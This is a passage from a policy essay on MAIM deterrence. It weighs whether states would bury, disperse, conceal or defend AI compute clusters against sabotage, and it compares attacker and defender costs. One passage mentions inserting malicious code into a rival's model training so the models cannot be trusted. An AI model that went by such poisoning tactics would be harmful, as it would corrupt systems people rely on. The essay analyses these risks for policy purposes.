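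Wildeford and Delaney outline a strategy the United States could adopt instead of accepting MAIM. Washington would promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, harden them, and make it difficult for China to judge how advanced the projects were or where to strike. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. They do not predict that Washington will choose it. If it did, China would have to find another way to stop the projects, negotiate, or live with them.

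An attack could also start the cycle, even if no government had planned for one. A country that had just lost most of its AI compute would probably move the rest to dispersed, hardened sites under military control, leaving the attacker with harder targets.

### Would protection calm a rival or alarm it?

Several RAND researchers want the United States to protect its AI compute because they think this would make war less likely. Mazarr proposes that Washington and Beijing promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He also proposes that US developers and armed forces make such an attack unrewarding by hiding, dispersing, defending and hardening parts of the country's AI infrastructure and adding spare capacity. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends a more resilient AI industry to deter conflict.

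Both proposals draw on the Cold War. Mazarr argues that peace then depended on each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate, and that MAIM inverts that logic by relying on a permanent threat to strike first.

The comparison works less well for clusters than for missile submarines. A submarine protects a country's ability to retaliate, which endangers a rival only if the rival attacks, whereas a fortified cluster protects the work that the rival fears. If that work might soon make the rival's nuclear weapons useless, the rival has a reason to attack before the fortifications are finished.

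The disagreement is therefore largely about how suddenly AI could change the balance of power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment allows one country to dominate. On that view, a rival's protected cluster would not be an emergency. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that once AI systems do AI research without people, a small lead could become an overwhelming one within months or years. They think a country that hardened its projects while refusing inspections would confirm its "belligerent intentions".

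Experience so far is not enough to choose between them. AI already does a growing share of AI research, which makes a sudden advance in software more plausible than it was. But a government would still have to build and deploy any new weapons the AI designed, which would take time and give rivals some warning.

### The argument that clusters will stay exposed

Hendrycks and colleagues expect size, heat, cost and delay to keep frontier clusters on the surface. Their cost estimate looks too high for a one-gigawatt cluster, which might cost $3 billion to $11 billion more to build underground. But the delay is a serious obstacle, because a developer that spends an extra year or two on tunnels falls behind one that builds on the surface. An underground site is also difficult to enlarge.

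Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat of sabotage is useful even if it does not deter a government, because that government would divert money and effort from research to protection, which would slow it down without an attack. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The comparison supports their claim about delay, since Iran has spent six years on Pickaxe Mountain. It gives less support for deterrence, because Iran kept digging, and the United States and Israel went to war again eight months after the June 2025 strikes.

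A country with a long lead might also accept a delay that a country in a close race would not. If the United States were two years ahead, it could lose a year to construction and still be ahead. China might bury a cluster if it expected to lose an open race anyway, because it would then give up less by building slowly.

Geography also makes a race between bombs and deeper burial likelier in China. A mountain would protect a Chinese cluster from the MOP, but an American cluster faces no comparable Chinese bomb. Rock would protect an American cluster mainly from missiles, smuggled explosives and drones, and lighter protection could stop some of those.

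### Delaney's estimates

In a later essay, Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divided the argument for MAIM into three claims and gave each a rough probability:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
- If so, China will sabotage American AI development enough to delay it by at least six months (60 per cent).
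- If both are true, the United States will back down and not risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. The same figures give a probability of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China causes a six-month delay but the United States continues. A cycle is most likely in that case, because the United States would know that China was willing to attack and would still have projects to protect. In the remaining 58 per cent of cases, China never causes a delay that long, although the United States might fortify its clusters anyway in case it did.

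These are one researcher's judgements, and the second may be too high for physical attacks alone. A strike that destroyed most American data centres but no chip factories might not cause a six-month delay. Delaney's definition also includes cyberattacks, covert sabotage and assassinations, which could together cause a six-month delay without any missile strikes.

Protecting compute would affect both of the last two claims. Delaney lists hardened underground data centres and distributed training among the reasons the United States might not back down, but replies that building such defences would take time and money, which might let China catch up. Delaney adds that China could insert malicious code into American training, or merely claim to have done so, and leave Washington unable to trust its own models for military work.

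### How much protection is enough?

A defender does not need to make its clusters invulnerable. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that MAIM relies on deterrence by denial, in which a government gives up a project because it expects the project to fail. Since the prize might be world dominance, the prospect of a delay would not deter a government. The attacker has to come close to guaranteeing failure, and MIRI doubts that sabotage can achieve this.

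MIRI's author reports that in two simulation exercises, players acting for the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both sides slowed down but didn't stop. Such games are weak evidence of how governments would behave, as the author accepts, but they suggest that rivals could keep sabotaging each other and repairing the damage for a long time without anyone needing a bunker.

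One of Mazarr's objections to MAIM supports the same conclusion. He argues that an attacker would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets, far more than the several dozen in the strike model described earlier. If he is right, dispersal already gives American compute most of the protection it needs against conventional attack, and burying it would add little. The case for protecting each site becomes stronger if the lower number is correct and developers concentrate more compute in giant campuses.

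MIRI's preferred remedy would apply before anyone had finished building a cluster that they could bury. It would shift the limit from advanced AI research to making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, which rivals can observe more easily. In return, governments would have to give up some benefits of advanced AI.

### An agreement not to fortify

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments could agree not to fortify their clusters, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences. The treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended areas each, with no more than 100 interceptors per area, and in 1974 they cut this to one area each. Leaving most of their territory open to attack reduced the pressure on each side to build more missiles to overcome the other's defences. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

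A limit on burial would be fairly easy to verify, because satellites would show the digging for a gigawatt cluster years before the site opened. In the 1980s American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the ABM Treaty, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and dismantled the radar. A government that spotted forbidden tunnelling early would have time to complain, negotiate or withdraw.

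The agreement would need to allow some protection, because others besides the two superpowers could attack. Iran damaged AWS's sites with drones, and terrorists could try the same. Governments could permit drone nets, air defences and thick roofs, which a MOP could still get through, but ban halls under more than a few metres of rock.

Cybersecurity is harder to divide in this way. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might want developers to stop short of RAND's highest security level, so that rivals can watch and disrupt their projects. But a treaty cannot ensure that only one country exploits a weakness. A network that Chinese intelligence can enter may also be open to Russian intelligence, and thieves could take the model itself.

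China would also have reason to see the bargain as unequal, because the United States is better able to attack distant clusters with conventional weapons. The ABM Treaty was easier to accept because each side could already destroy the other with nuclear missiles. China might therefore want something in return, such as more access to chips or limits on American AI development.

Opinion in Washington is divided as well. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control on the grounds that AI could increase a state's power. Dodge also wrote the earlier paper that called for weapons able to reach deep bunkers. By contrast, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that countries could dismantle data centres and chip plants, as the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required navies to scrap ships, and could make their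 projects easier to observe and sabotage.

Talks are at least possible. According to CNAS, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussion. No public proposal from either government covers fortifying data centres.

A ban on tunnels would not stop a government from protecting its compute in other ways. A reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article defends *Superintelligence Strategy* and suggests that states might agree to keep their compute centralised even when they no longer need to, and to disclose how much they have, where it is and what it does. Those promises would be much harder to check than a ban on tunnels, because a hundred modest data centres look the same whether they serve customers or train one model together.

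### Cheaper protection than depth

*When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommends spreading data centres over a wider area. A developer could build ten 100-megawatt sites instead of one gigawatt site, paying for more substations, guards and fibre but not for tunnels. An attacker would have ten places to find and reach. The number of missiles needed might rise less than tenfold, because each site would have fewer buildings.

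Training one model across those sites is harder. Usually, each group of chips works on different data, and all the groups combine their results after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, a full exchange would be two terabytes and take 40 seconds over a 400-gigabit link. If the chips compute for 10 seconds in each step and then wait for the exchange, they are idle 80 per cent of the time.

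Developers can avoid most of that wait by exchanging results less often. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers used a method called DiLoCo to show that small models could train well with an exchange every 500 steps. In the example, the chips would work for 5,000 seconds and wait for 40, so they would be idle less than 1 per cent of the time. The method may lose some efficiency with very large models or many sites. Faster links also help, and Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres.

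But distributed training weakens other kinds of protection. The sites need fibre links that a saboteur could cut, and a network spread across a country is hard to air-gap. More sites also mean more employees whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit. A government that fears hackers more than bombs might therefore prefer a single guarded site to dispersed clusters.

Air defence would probably cost less per gigawatt than burial. A Patriot battery with its missiles costs about $1.1 billion by a common estimate, or 2 to 4 per cent of the price of a gigawatt cluster. One battery could protect several sites close together, but large numbers of cheap drones could exhaust its interceptors. Armies also have too few batteries already, and any placed beside data centres could not defend air bases. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* expects giant AI campuses to become high-value targets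 that could change defence planning, particularly in the Indo-Pacific region.

A gigawatt cluster is too large to hide, but its owner could conceal what it does. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM requires countries to observe each other's progress, which is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. A developer could move its most important work among ordinary commercial sites, forcing an attacker to guess which to hit or attack them all. That would endanger the sites' other customers. Defense.info warns that military work in a shared data centre can make the whole building a legal target.

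Spare capacity is the most expensive of these measures if the chips sit idle. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts spending on compute clusters by America's largest technology companies at about $670 billion in 2026. A tenth of that, $67 billion, would buy one or two gigawatts of reserve capacity. But a government could get a similar reserve in an emergency by taking over chips that serve customers. Spare transformers and coolers would cost far less and help repair the damage most likely to stop a site.

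### Attackers have alternatives to heavier bombs

A buried cluster's coolers and substation would still be outside, within reach of ordinary missiles, so an attacker would not necessarily want a better penetrator. The defender would then add spare coolers, armour the substation or bring in more air defences rather than dig deeper.

An attacker could also target the equipment before it reaches the mountain. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) lists transformers, copper cable, rare-earth magnets and fibre among the materials American data centres depend on. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a government project built with existing suppliers could install Chinese-made components that allow spying or sabotage. Moving those supply chains to the United States would take years. A blockade of Taiwan or an attack on its chip factories would affect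 buried and surface clusters alike.

Cyberattacks are easier to deny and less likely to start a war, so Delaney puts them at the bottom of the scale of possible Chinese actions. An action-reaction cycle seems most likely at this level. The attacker finds a flaw and uses it, the defender discovers the attack and closes the flaw, and the attacker looks for another or recruits an employee. Each round could take weeks or months, and neither government would have to announce it.

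A nuclear explosion high above the United States is at the top of Delaney's scale. It would produce an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics and the power grid. Rock would help shield chips inside a mountain, but a cluster there would still stop if the grid failed. Delaney thinks a few such explosions could set AI development back by years. Such an attack would harm most of the country, and the United States would probably treat it as the start of a nuclear war.

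### The contest may end before the digging does

The AI Futures Project's "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of 10 November 2026 forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. Its forecasters gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at nearly all tasks before 2028. If construction took three to five years, an underground gigawatt cluster started in January 2027 would open between 2030 and 2032. The prototype programme for the MOP's successor runs until September 2028.

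If those forecasts are right, neither new bunkers nor new bombs will be ready when one country might pull decisively ahead. Governments would have to rely on measures they could take within months, such as isolating networks, moving work between sites and installing drone defences. A government that expected superintelligence in 2027 would have little reason to start digging a bunker to protect its AI compute during that period.

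The race could last longer than forecast, or a pause or an agreement could lengthen it. A slower race would make burial more practical, but it would also make the threat seem less urgent, so governments might still not start digging. They might dig later if they already relied on very capable AI and wanted to keep it running in a war, which would be more like protecting a command post than racing to build superintelligence.

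The table compares the main moves and gives rough costs. The missile figures assume 20 cruise missiles per gigawatt site, at $2.6 million each, and leave out ships, aircraft and the consequences of retaliation.

| Defender's move | Likely reply | Defender's cost and time | Attacker's cost and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the training network | Recruit insiders or tamper with equipment | Slower research; basic isolation in months, the highest security level in 2028 or later | Probably millions of dollars; months to years |
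| Split one gigawatt among ten sites | Hit more sites, cut fibre links or attack chip factories | Extra substations, links and staff; one to two years for new sites | Up to $520 million in missiles; weeks if it has them in stock |
| Conceal which sites do frontier work | Spy on the developer or treat every site as a target | Little money; weeks to months | Years of intelligence work, or several times as many missiles |
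| Add air defences | Use drone swarms, decoys or faster missiles | About $1.1 billion for a Patriot battery; possibly years of waiting | $20 million to $50 million for 1,000 long-range drones; months |
| Stockpile transformers and coolers | Strike again after repairs, or hit the server halls | Far less than spare chips; months to years for delivery | About $52 million in missiles for each new strike; days to weeks |
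| Keep a tenth of new compute in reserve | Attack chip factories | About $67 billion at 2026 spending; one to two years | Hundreds of millions of dollars in missiles; weeks, but with a high risk of wider war |
| Bury a gigawatt cluster | Hit coolers and substations; possibly develop a new penetrator | $3 billion to $11 billion extra; three to five years in all | About $52 million for each missile strike; for a new penetrator, $169 million requested for one year and prototypes until 2028 |
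| Agree not to fortify | Accept and monitor by satellite, or disperse secretly | Little money, but clusters stay exposed; the ABM Treaty took two and a half years to negotiate | The same, if both sides accept the limit |
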